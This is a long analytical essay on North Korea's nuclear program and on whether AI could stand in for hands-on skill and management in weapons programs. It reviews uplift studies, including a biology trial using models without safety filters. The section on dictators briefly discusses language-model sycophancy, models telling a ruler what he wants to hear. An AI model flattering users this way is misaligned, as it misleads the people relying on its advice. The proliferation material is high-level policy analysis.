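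The best outside evidence on how North Korea's scientists worked comes from Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, who visited the country seven times between 2004 and 2010, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Hinge Points*. No other foreign weapons expert has had comparable access. But his hosts chose what he saw, and they showed him plants that made fissile material but never a weapon. He is also a critic of American policy toward the country, and that criticism is the main argument of the book he later wrote with Elliot Serbin.

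### Soviet training and the Yongbyon site

In 1956 North Korea became a founding member of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. Several hundred North Koreans studied nuclear subjects in the Soviet Union over the following decades. Soviet specialists helped set up a research center at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and supplied a small research reactor that started up in 1965.

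Hymans lists North Korea with Libya as a state that got its first research reactor only after deciding to seek the bomb. But by 1980, his own start date for the weapons program, North Korea had been running one for fifteen years. Its scientists were more experienced than he assumed, so inexperience is a weaker explanation for their slow progress.

The Soviet Union did not supply a plutonium plant. Around 1980 North Korea began building a larger reactor of its own, based on a British type from the 1950s whose design had been published. The reactor started up in 1986, and North Korean engineers also built a plant to separate plutonium from its fuel. Libya had full drawings and manuals but never got that far. Such documents were evidently much more useful to people who already had nuclear training and heavy industry.

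North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. In a 1994 report, the IAEA described inconsistencies between the country's first declaration and what its inspectors had found. The inspectors suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

### The freeze of 1994 to 2002

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor, its plutonium plant and two much larger reactors it was building. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two modern power reactors, which were never completed. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the frozen plants.

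American intelligence agencies judged in the mid-1990s that North Korea might already have one or two weapons. Hecker and Serbin, in *Hinge Points*, count no weapons as late as 2001. No outsider has produced proof either way. If the agencies were right, North Korea built its first weapon within about 14 years of Hymans's start date, faster than Pakistan did.

The agreement collapsed after the Bush administration accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea disabled the agency's monitoring equipment that December. On-site monitoring ended on December 31, according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007).

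The reactor was running again within about two months, and the staff began separating plutonium from fuel that had sat in storage since 1994. Iraq's nuclear scientists lost much of their ability over a similar period. The North Koreans probably kept theirs because they stayed together at one site during the freeze and looked after idle plants they expected to use again.

### What Hecker saw

On Hecker's first visit, in January 2004, Yongbyon's director, Ri Hong Sop, let him hold a sealed glass jar of newly produced plutonium. Hecker wanted to feel whether it was warm, as plutonium should be. The visit convinced him that the staff could produce plutonium, but he told the Senate that he had seen no proof that they could make a weapon from it.

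In August 2005 Ri told Hecker that he could not see the plants because the staff were extracting plutonium from the reactor's latest run. Hecker returned in 2007 and 2008 to check that North Korea was disabling the site under a new agreement, and he visited the laboratories where technicians handled plutonium in sealed cabinets. Hecker and Serbin describe the operation as small but functional, with primitive safety practices. An American laboratory would not have been allowed to work that way. But a first weapon requires little material, and a ruler who accepts the risk to his workers can do without some of the organization that a safe laboratory needs.

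North Korea conducted its first test in October 2006. It had told China to expect an explosion of about four kilotons and got less than one. No other country's first test had been so weak. Hymans counts it as a failure. Hecker, who arrived three weeks later, thought the scientists must have learned a lot from it and would almost certainly try again. They succeeded in May 2009, 31 months after the first attempt. Livermore, with the whole American weapons program to learn from, had needed about two years to recover from its failed tests of 1953. By that comparison, the North Koreans learned from failure at a respectable pace.

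On his last visit, in November 2010, officials surprised Hecker by showing him a modern centrifuge plant. The country's known dealings with the Khan network had begun at least 13 years earlier. North Korea may have learned to enrich uranium in less time than that. *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, dates an enrichment hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, to 2003, though this does not show when the machines inside first ran. If Kangson came first, the people who built the plant Hecker saw had already practiced there.

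Hecker also saw the foundations of a light-water reactor that North Korea was building without foreign contractors. In late 2023, the IAEA first noticed signs that it was starting up. Thirteen years is a long time to build a small reactor, even for a country that had never built that type. Officials told Hecker that the reactor was for electricity, so North Korea may have delayed it by assigning engineers to weapons work first.

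Three more weapons tests followed between 2013 and 2016, and a sixth, by far the most powerful, in September 2017. Hecker and Serbin write that North Korea acquired a hydrogen bomb capability and intercontinental missiles that year "much sooner than anyone had predicted". This was not quick by the standard of other states, since the sixth test came almost eleven years after the first, whereas China went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb in less than three. Forecasters may have come to expect too little of the North Korean program.

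### How the regime kept the work going

The program survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and international sanctions from 2006 onward. In 2013 Kim Jong Un made it party policy to develop nuclear weapons and the economy at the same time. In practice, the policy protected the weapons budget in a country where much of the population was short of food. A government that had to win elections could hardly have kept up such spending for so long.

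The work continued after Kim Il Sung died in 1994 and after Kim Jong Il died in 2011. Kim Jong Il had a severe stroke in August 2008, and his circle spent the following months arranging the succession, but the successful test still came the next spring. Kim Jong Un has kept up his family's personal interest in the program. *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns* (Cho, 2025) reports that he visited a nuclear materials plant and the weapons research institute in January 2025. He also visited a new enrichment plant in June 2026.

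The technical leaders also stayed in the program. Ri Hong Sop, who showed Hecker the plutonium in 2004, headed the nuclear weapons institute by 2017. After that year's test, Kim gave a banquet for the scientists, and state media published photographs of Ri at his side. The regime has also built new apartment blocks for scientists in Pyongyang, where people need the state's permission to live. During the same years, Kim purged many senior officials and had his uncle executed, with no visible effect on the pace of testing.

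North Korea met two of Hymans's three conditions for a well-managed project. It gave its scientists ample resources by local standards and appealed to their patriotism. In 2006 its officials asked Hecker to tell America that the test had worked and that the people were "filled with pride". It is unknown whether the project met the third condition, that scientists control their own work. The fifth test took place on the anniversary of the state's founding, which suggests that politicians had some influence on the schedule. No insider has published an account like those of the Iraqi scientists, so outsiders cannot tell whether a North Korean engineer can safely say that a deadline is impossible.

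### The arsenal in 2026

SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes Kristensen and Korda's estimates, raised its estimate of North Korea's assembled warheads from 50 to 60 in the year to January 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026), the estimate has doubled since 2023. SIPRI thinks that nearly all of the warheads are simpler fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear. North Korea has displayed several intercontinental missiles, but there is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for any of them.

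Estimates of North Korea's potential arsenal are uncertain because most of it depends on a stock of highly enriched uranium whose size is poorly known. SIPRI reports that independent estimates of that stock at the start of 2025 ranged from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. The plutonium stock is far smaller, at roughly 40 kilograms, and is known more precisely because North Korea declared part of it in 2008.

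The table combines the IAEA's findings from satellite images and state media photographs with the James Martin Center's dates for the older buildings. The IAEA's findings are taken from reports in The Straits Times (*North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*), The Korea Times (*N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026) and Arab News.

| Site | What outsiders know |
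|---|---|
| Yongbyon, original enrichment plant | Completed in 2010 and enlarged in 2013 and 2022; exterior of a further extension finished by late October 2026 |
| Yongbyon, second enrichment plant | Begun in December 2024; Kim Jong Un visited it in June 2026 |
| Kangson | Main hall completed in 2003; an annex apparently began operating in January 2026 |
| Kusong | Believed to have an enrichment plant; few details are public |
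| Yongbyon, plutonium reactor | Probably still running, 40 years after it started up |
| Yongbyon, light-water reactor | Operating since April 2026 |

The pace of building has increased. Nine years separated the 2013 and 2022 enlargements at Yongbyon, but North Korea has since added an annex, a second plant and another extension in about four years, as one would expect if staff were repeating a task they had learned. A building's exterior shows little about how well the machines inside it run, and the regime chooses which photographs to publish. But the IAEA found that the layout in the June photographs matched what it had seen of the new building during construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

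The growth also seems to be mostly North Korea's own work. In April 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had seen no evidence of Russian technology in the weapons program, but that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about the two countries' cooperation (Newsmax, *UN Watchdog*, 2026).

### Inefficiency

North Korea's record fits Hymans's prediction of a slow program. By his dates, the program took longer than any other successful one on his list, even excluding the eight years it was frozen. It produced no proven weapon in the 14 years before the freeze, and its first test was disappointing.

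Poverty could explain much of this as easily as bad management. North Korea built its reactor and plutonium plant with little outside help, and its economy began to shrink around 1990, when Soviet aid stopped. Excluding the freeze, the project took 18 years to reach the 2006 test, as long as Pakistan's, though Pakistan had European suppliers, Chinese help and American tolerance. The program's later growth is a bigger problem for Hymans's argument, because it happened under the same kind of rule.

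If inefficiency explains North Korea's slow progress, foreign governments would usually have decades to respond to other personalist regimes' weapons programs, but those programs could still succeed.

### Delay by diplomacy

Hecker and Serbin argue that North Korea pursued weapons and a better relationship with Washington together, and that American decisions at several "hinge points" pushed it toward weapons. They reject the common view that American diplomacy failed because North Korea kept breaking its promises. Their main example is the collapse of the 1994 agreement. Another is 2012, when the Obama administration dropped a new deal after North Korea attempted to launch a satellite. The deal would have returned observers to Yongbyon and stopped the centrifuges there. The centrifuge plant doubled in size over the next couple of years.

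The freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which would have multiplied its output. Without the agreement, the country could have had a large arsenal well before 2010. Diplomacy therefore seems to have limited the number of weapons more than it delayed the first one.

This reading has weak points. North Korea was dealing with the Khan network during the freeze, so it was opening a second route to the bomb while the first was closed. Hecker and Serbin themselves write that its diplomats negotiated mostly to buy time in 2005 and again after 2009, and that the country could have reversed the disablement of 2007 and 2008 in less than a year. We can only guess what Kim Jong Il would have accepted in exchange for giving up the bomb entirely. But the freeze did not depend on his sincerity, because inspectors could see that the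 reactor was off.

Other governments can learn from this that even a very isolated dictator may accept limits in return for something he wants, and that partial limits are worth having. Such a bargain requires visible plants to freeze, so it would have done little in Libya, where most of the program's equipment was in boxes.

### Persistence

The third possible explanation is that a badly run state can succeed if it keeps working at it. North Korea's program has had the same site for six decades, some of the same leaders for at least 13 years and the support of three successive rulers. It recovered from a failed test, a long freeze and an economic collapse. Persistence explains the period since 2003 better than the other two do, because the regime's institutions did not noticeably improve and talks did not hold the program back for long.

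Long effort helps a nuclear program only if the same people can learn from it. North Korea began with people the Soviet Union had trained and kept them working on plants they had built themselves, so each decade added to what they knew. Libya tried for up to 33 years but failed, because its staff had to start over when it changed suppliers and offices.

North Korea also had time. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon and held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. China, which did not want the regime to collapse, kept trading with it. Saddam Hussein had neither protection, and he started a war before his program was ready.

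If persistence is the best explanation, the regimes to worry about are those that can keep a trained team together, survive the death of a leader and deter an attack. Few personalist dictatorships can do all three, and North Korea could not pass these advantages on to Syria, which it helped to build a plutonium-production reactor. Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007. Bashar al-Assad's government did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again.

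## Whether AI could stand in for hands-on skill

North Korea's engineers learned from Soviet teachers and then from decades of work on their own plants. Some analysts think artificial intelligence could spare a new program much of that time. They mainly mean large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The European Leadership Network's *The Fast and the Deadly* (2024) makes a strong version of the claim, that AI could help people who now lack the knowledge to produce fissile material acquire weapons capabilities.

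Documents alone have never replaced hands-on skill. Libya had full drawings and manuals and still enriched no uranium. But when something goes wrong, the user of a language model can describe the problem and ask what to try next, which a manual doesn't allow. People disagree about how far such exchanges can replace a colleague who has done the work.

### The case that AI compresses tacit knowledge

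Allison and Herzog argue that AI may be the most radical of the technologies that help states build nuclear weapons. AI companies want their models to excel at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those abilities. A model designed for office work or drug research therefore acquires some skills relevant to weapons, though nobody intended it. Inexperienced staff could use such a model to work through the scientific literature and the steps of weaponization. Allison and Herzog write that, in the worst case, the best systems might rival entire weapons design teams within a few years. States that had thought the bomb too difficult to build might then try.

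Kemp's history of centrifuges offers further support, though they do not use it this way, because it suggests that ordinary industry can supply much of the necessary skill. Language models should be better at teaching ordinary trades than weapons work, because books, videos and online forums describe those trades far more fully. A country short of good technicians might train them faster and send fewer students abroad, which would also give foreign intelligence agencies less to notice.

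To support the claim that AI compresses tacit knowledge, Allison and Herzog cite two 2025 papers whose titles concern the tacit knowledge of language models themselves. A model may well have learned patterns that nobody wrote down as rules, but it does not follow that a technician can acquire a feel for the work by reading the model's answers.

Allison and Herzog also concede that AI expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's, and that people must still review the results of complex, high-stakes tasks. A program that turns to AI because it has no experienced staff cannot do this review, and may follow a wrong answer for months.

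### The case that new technology changes little by itself

Alexander Montgomery, who had studied the Khan network, is much more skeptical. New technologies "do not independently help or hinder proliferation", writes Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, an essay from 2025. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages:

- diffusion, when new users gain access to it;
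- adoption, when they put it into production or widespread use;
- integration, when they change their existing systems to fit it;
- stabilization, when other governments act to contain its effects.

A gain at one stage can disappear at the next. Lack of tacit knowledge does its damage at the adoption stage.

Montgomery tests the argument on the Khan network because he thinks diffusion should have worked especially well there. The stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they left out the reasons for the design choices. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two in countries that developed a simpler type themselves. Khan's customers also used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies trace their purchases. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed the programs that received it. The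 comparison is uneven, since Pakistan was building a more complicated machine with a weaker industry than many of the other countries had, but it still shows that taking a shortcut can slow a program.

Allison and Herzog reply that such cases involved hardware, whereas commercial AI is spreading everywhere, so most states will already have people who can use it. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. The analogy is weaker than it looks because the racers already had the skill the army needed, flying drones, whereas being good at questioning a chatbot does not teach someone to run an enrichment plant.

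Even so, the reply exposes a gap in Montgomery's argument. Khan's customers lacked an explanation of the design, and people use language models to get explanations. Montgomery discusses AI mostly as a tool for detecting secret programs and does not consider it as a teacher. His history is therefore good evidence against expecting much from plans and equipment, but weaker evidence about coaching.

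### A model built on assumptions

Allison and Herzog also present a mathematical model of the contest between states that hide weapons programs and states that try to detect them. The model produces precise figures for different rates of AI progress, and a reader could easily mistake these figures for measurements of what AI does.

The model uses two index numbers. *P* stands for a proliferator's ability to avoid detection and starts at 20. *D* stands for the rest of the world's ability to detect a program and starts at 50. *P* grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, while *D* rises in two steps, to 55 in the third year and 59 in the seventh. The difference, *P* − *D*, is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI. States begin secret attempts at a constant rate, λ, of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is

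*R*(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ λ [1 − Pr(detection)] d*t*

The three basic scenarios differ only in how fast *P* grows. The paper gives the overtaking date for the first scenario, and the dates for the other two can be calculated from its formulas.

| Scenario | Assumed doubling time for *P* | Year in which *P* overtakes *D* | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
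| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |

The results depend almost entirely on the overtaking date. In the model, detection is nearly certain before that date and soon afterward falls to a minimum of 10 percent, so about nine attempts in ten go undetected. Multiplying the remaining years by 0.05 and 0.9 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published figures. Even if *P* reached its ceiling on the first day, the result would be only 0.45.

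Allison and Herzog took their growth rates from the recent spread of 3D printing and similar tools, from the pace of computer hardware and the interval between two OpenAI models, and from a rule that some AI capabilities double every seven months. None of these measures how much AI speeds up a technician's learning. *P* also measures concealment, and the model does not allow a program to fail for lack of skill. It counts an undetected attempt as a success, so in the model Libya's project would have succeeded if nobody had noticed it.

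The rate of attempts has a similar problem, because one justification for 0.05 a year is based on the states that least need an AI teacher. The justification is that about ten advanced states already understand the whole process of producing nuclear fuel, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret program.

Skill enters the model only in a variant where more states try to build nuclear weapons because proliferators have a large lead. Allison and Herzog suppose that two or three more states might try once AI has eroded the need for tacit knowledge, and they raise the rate of attempts to as much as four times its normal level. The expected number in the fastest scenario then rises from 0.40 to 1.44. How governments would react is conjecture, and the model also assumes the effect they would be reacting to.

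The paper's formulas for detection conflict as well. With the published settings, they are:

- Equation 2: Pr(detection) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.4 × RAI))
- Equation 5: Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(0.4 × RAI))

As proliferators pull ahead, detection becomes less likely under equation 5, as the paper describes, but more likely under equation 2. With the paper's figures, equation 5 gives about 0.16, 0.25 and 0.40 for the three scenarios. Equation 2 gives 0.32, 0.22 and 0.05, which would mean that faster AI progress makes undetected programs rarer. Allison and Herzog evidently used equation 5, and equation 2 has a sign error that is repeated in a formula in their first appendix. They also state that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but under equation 5 it would lower the risk by only about 6 percent.

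These slips do not affect the main results. Allison and Herzog say the model is meant to organize the problem rather than predict outcomes, and it is useful for that. In the model, for example, large early improvements in detection would halve the expected number in the middle scenario but make almost no difference in the fastest one.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The closest measurement of AI's effect on hands-on work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the Internet, and 76 to use only the Internet. Neither group received instruction in the tasks. The models came from Anthropic,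 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main test was whether participants could complete three linked tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI, or had no effect.

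The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their post-trial analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the range includes no benefit.

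The most informative task for the debate about tacit knowledge was growing cells, which requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy. Biologists traditionally learn this from a mentor. Almost 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates was larger and significant. But the 55 percent who succeeded without AI had no mentor either, so some of what experts call tacit knowledge may be learnable by anyone with a laboratory, videos and permission to keep trying.

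AI helped much less when the task depended on exact technical details. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for supplies sooner than the others but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and the AI users' belief that the models were helping them declined over the weeks.

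The trial differs from a weapons program in ways that could overstate or understate how useful AI would be there. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, allowed unlimited attempts and in some tasks returned test results within a day. A secret program has to build its own plants, has little material to waste, and may wait months to learn whether something worked. But weapons programs mostly employ trained engineers, who could recognize a bad answer and ask better questions. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, which is a short time to learn a trade. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so a longer trial might have found a bigger difference in completion.

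The age of the models is another limit. All three companies have since released much stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in the result. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main test in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

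### What can be written, coached or practiced

The trial's uneven results suggest that AI's usefulness depends on the kind of knowledge a task requires. The table applies that idea to earlier nuclear programs.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What a language model might add |
|---|---|---|
| What people have written down | The manuals that Libya bought | Faster searching, translation and explanation |
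| What an experienced person could explain if asked | Why Iran's centrifuges broke after assembly | Possible causes to check, if staff can describe the fault and reject bad suggestions |
| What people learn by repeating the work | American designers' sense of whether a scratched part still mattered | General advice, but not the experience |
| What only a test can show | North Korea's weak first explosion | Help in interpreting results that the program already has |

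In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, written answers from Livermore's designers helped three newcomers reach a credible design on paper, which gives some idea of what coaching can do. But those designers had real test data, most of it secret. A language model trained on public text lacks that data, so its answers would be least reliable on questions that the public literature does not settle.

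*Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the views of specialists, finding that AI has brought an evolution and not yet a revolution. The U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the study, and the Vienna research center VCDNP published the report in January 2026. The research took a year and included interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions. Respondents described AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They expected it to help with simulation and manufacturing efficiency if good data was available, but not to remove the need for fissile material or for experience in assembling and maintaining complex systems.

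These are informed opinions, and only 20 to 42 people answered each nuclear question. Bajema and Zarka warn that the slow pace of the nuclear field can make its experts complacent about AI. Their report is dated September 2025, so the answers reflect models no newer than those in the biology trial. Bajema and Zarka also say without qualification that AI cannot teach practical expertise, but the result for growing cells makes that claim a little less certain.

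They are less clear about who would gain most from AI. In the main text, the greatest benefit goes to states that already have expertise and resources, but an appendix suggests that AI may matter more to countries new to nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. Both can be true if the largest gains go to countries that have capable engineers but no bomb. Such a country could check the AI's advice and would still have much to learn. Brazil in 1978 would have fitted this description much better than Libya.

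Bajema and Zarka would change their assessment if, for example, AI were combined with robots that can do delicate physical work, or if a model mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology or advanced science on its own. Robots would matter most for hands-on skill, because people would no longer have to do all of the practice themselves. A program would still need staff who could set up the machines and recognize when they had gone wrong, and Bajema and Zarka expect AI to create some new demands for tacit knowledge of this kind.

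### What AI companies have reported

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the conclusions in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Allison and Herzog cite only one on help with weapons work, OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not sufficient for proliferation, though it could change the information available to a proliferator compared with ordinary search tools. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that a newer model, o3-mini, could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but that it had tested the model only with unclassified information and could not assess some steps of the work.

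Since 2024, Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, to test its models for nuclear risks. The agency's staff know which answers are correct, so these tests are probably more informative than a company's own. But Anthropic said in its 2025 system cards that it does not publish the results.

The published conclusions therefore support the skeptics only weakly. They concern models that are now old, come from companies that want to sell their products, and deal mainly with the information a model provides. The gap between language models' high scores on biology tests and the novices' results shows that a person who gets a correct answer to a technical question may not be able to act on it.

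Newer work deals more with how to govern AI than with how much it can teach. Herzog's essay "From Proliferation to Restraint", in *The Nonproliferation Review*, is about AI's effect on the politics of weapons of mass destruction, according to the *New Tools & Emerging Technologies* page of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The center held a conference on AI and nuclear and biological weapons at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, and published principles for governing AI uses related to these weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), argue that AI laboratories' decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from the weapons.

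Companies and governments could make those decisions with better evidence. Researchers could run a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, giving trained technicians an unfamiliar but harmless industrial task and comparing those who had a current AI model with those who did not. The trial would not need secret information, and its participants would resemble the people who staff a weapons program more closely than those in any published study do.

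## Whether AI could stand in for management and state capacity

Hussein Kamel's deadlines hurt Iraq's program in ways that better-trained technicians could not have fixed. If rulers and weak institutions caused much of the delay after 1970, AI would help a new program most by doing the work of its managers, reviewers and record keepers. Nobody has published a case of a state trying this. Bajema and Zarka say that few historical cases or solid datasets exist on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and that much of the literature is speculative. The evidence therefore has to come from research on dictatorships, earlier technology transfers and software companies.

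### A second opinion for the ruler

AI might ease the principal-agent problem by giving a ruler a source of advice outside his own program. Perón could probably have learned from a language model within a minute that Ronald Richter's claim to have produced controlled nuclear fusion was implausible. The advice would also not have come from someone with a laboratory to promote, as A. Q. Khan's criticism of Munir Khan's work did.

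Language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a vain ruler might hear only what he wants to hear. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), AI advice made participants less polarized. Sycophancy weakened that effect, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the sycophancy, and participants did not prefer a more sycophantic model. This is encouraging for using AI as a check on experts, but a ruler's staff could pick a more agreeable model for him, and no participant was in that position.

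An AI model is less useful when the relevant facts exist only inside the program. Nothing in the scientific literature contradicted the exaggerated 1990 report to Saddam, since a program like Iraq's could have produced kilograms of enriched uranium by then. Someone had to take a measurement to catch the error, and the people who could do that were the scientists whose work was in question.

Better information might also encourage a ruler to interfere more. With an AI adviser, Kamel might have disputed his scientists' choice of method as well as their dates. Hymans blames interference for most of the damage, so he would presumably expect such a tool to hurt a program. Braut-Hegghammer emphasizes that nobody could supervise the scientists, which gives her more reason to expect it to help.

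### Staff, plans and records

AI could also reduce the number of specialists a program needs. If software did more of the calculation, translation and paperwork, a state with few trained people might more easily staff a weapons team as small as South Africa's, and a smaller team is easier to keep secret. But most people in a nuclear program build and run the plants that make fissile material, and such software replaces few of them.

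Planning and record keeping look easier for AI to handle. An AI system that logged decisions and tracked equipment might have spared Libya some of its lost records and the United States some of its trouble with Fogbank. But Bajema and Zarka point out that today's AI can act directly only on what someone has already turned into data. A program with unreliable records and absent staff has little usable data, so the states that most need administrative help are the least prepared to use AI for it.

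### Dictators and bad feedback

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can make an autocrat's mistakes worse. They treat governments as systems that try a policy, look for signs of whether it worked and then adjust. In democracies, voters, journalists and opposition parties supply many of those signs, though imperfectly. Autocrats silence most of these people and rely on their own officials for figures, which the officials have reasons to distort. Software trained on these figures learns the distortions. The ruler's ideology also influences what he asks the software to look for, so its results confirm his beliefs while appearing objective.

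Their examples come from China. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an internet system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials bypassed the system and punished the doctor who raised the alarm. In an antipoverty campaign whose success Xi Jinping credited partly to big data and AI, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics. In both cases the technology worked, but the people supplying the information had reason to fear reporting the truth.

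In a related argument, a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) claims that citizens who fear repression hide what they think, so more repression makes a regime's data less useful and its AI worse. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) complicates the older theory behind this argument by noting that heavy repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the dictator is. That may protect a ruler from revolt, but if he doesn't know that his centrifuges are breaking, his enemies' ignorance of the problem doesn't help him.

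These arguments apply only partly to weapons programs. Farrell and his co-authors were writing mainly about software trained on a regime's own data. A language model trained on text from around the world contains knowledge the regime did not produce, so its output could have contradicted Richter's claims. Their argument is more persuasive when the ruler uses AI to monitor his own scientists, because the scientists supply the data.

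Monitoring also requires deciding how suspicious to be. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes this dilemma in political policing, where a low threshold for raising an alarm punishes harmless people and a high one misses real threats. Laboratory experiments often fail, and a low threshold would flag ordinary failures as sabotage or fraud. Scientists would learn to avoid risky experiments or hide their results, much as they did under Saddam.

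Rulers often caused their own ignorance. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how repression raises what a dictator stands to lose, which leads him to value loyalty over competence and makes serious mistakes more likely. A language model can give such a ruler competent advice, but he would still have reason to prefer loyal people. If he has put a relative in charge of the program, the relative will probably be the one who interprets the model's advice.

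AI does not win the staff's commitment either. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) observes that surveillance lets an autocrat see more but that his agents can still shirk, defect or disobey. Lian is writing about the people who enforce a regime's orders, but surveillance has a similar limit with scientists, since a camera can show that they are at their desks without showing whether they are trying. Hymans suspected that Iran's best scientists may not have wanted to build a bomb for their rulers.

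### How states absorb a technology

Montgomery explains why states often gain little from access to a technology. A state needs what he calls absorption capacity, which includes money, the ability to concentrate on a problem and experiment, and a mature organization. It then has to reorganize its existing work around the new technology, which poor governance, weak motivation or resistance from its own institutions can prevent.

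The Khan network shows how the obstacles combine. When Pakistan adopted Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, it had to change all its enrichment plans, which caused delays. Khan later said that his Iranian and Libyan customers lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Montgomery expects other governments to respond to any real advantage from a new technology with tighter controls and better monitoring, making its net effect small over time.

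Montgomery's argument about the first stages of adoption is weaker for AI than it was for Khan's designs, because it is far easier to start using a chatbot than to start a centrifuge plant. The argument applies better to using AI for management, because an AI system cannot coordinate a program unless several offices give it accurate records and somebody with authority acts on the results. Where offices compete for the ruler's favor, each has a reason to keep bad news out of the shared system.

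### What happened in software companies

Software is the best place to look for AI's effect on organizations, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record almost every step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the year before. Adopting successive generations of tools, from text completion to agents that work alone, raised the number of recorded code changes by 180 percent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of finished releases rose by only 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps did not increase.

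The headline gap is slightly overstated. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the team calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, since those agents cannot publish software. Without these agents, code changes rose 140 percent, still far more than 30 percent.

Demirer and his co-authors explain the gap by the work people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. A simplified version of their model, with one AI stage and one human stage, is

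*Y* = [*a* · *X*^(−3) + (1 − *a*) · *H*^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Here *X* is what the AI stage produces, *H* is human effort, *a* is the weight of the AI stage, and *Y* is the finished output. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1 and *a* is one half, a value chosen only for illustration. If *X* rises by 180 percent to 2.8, *Y* rises by about 24 percent. Even if *X* grew without limit, *Y* could rise by only about 26 percent unless people also did more.

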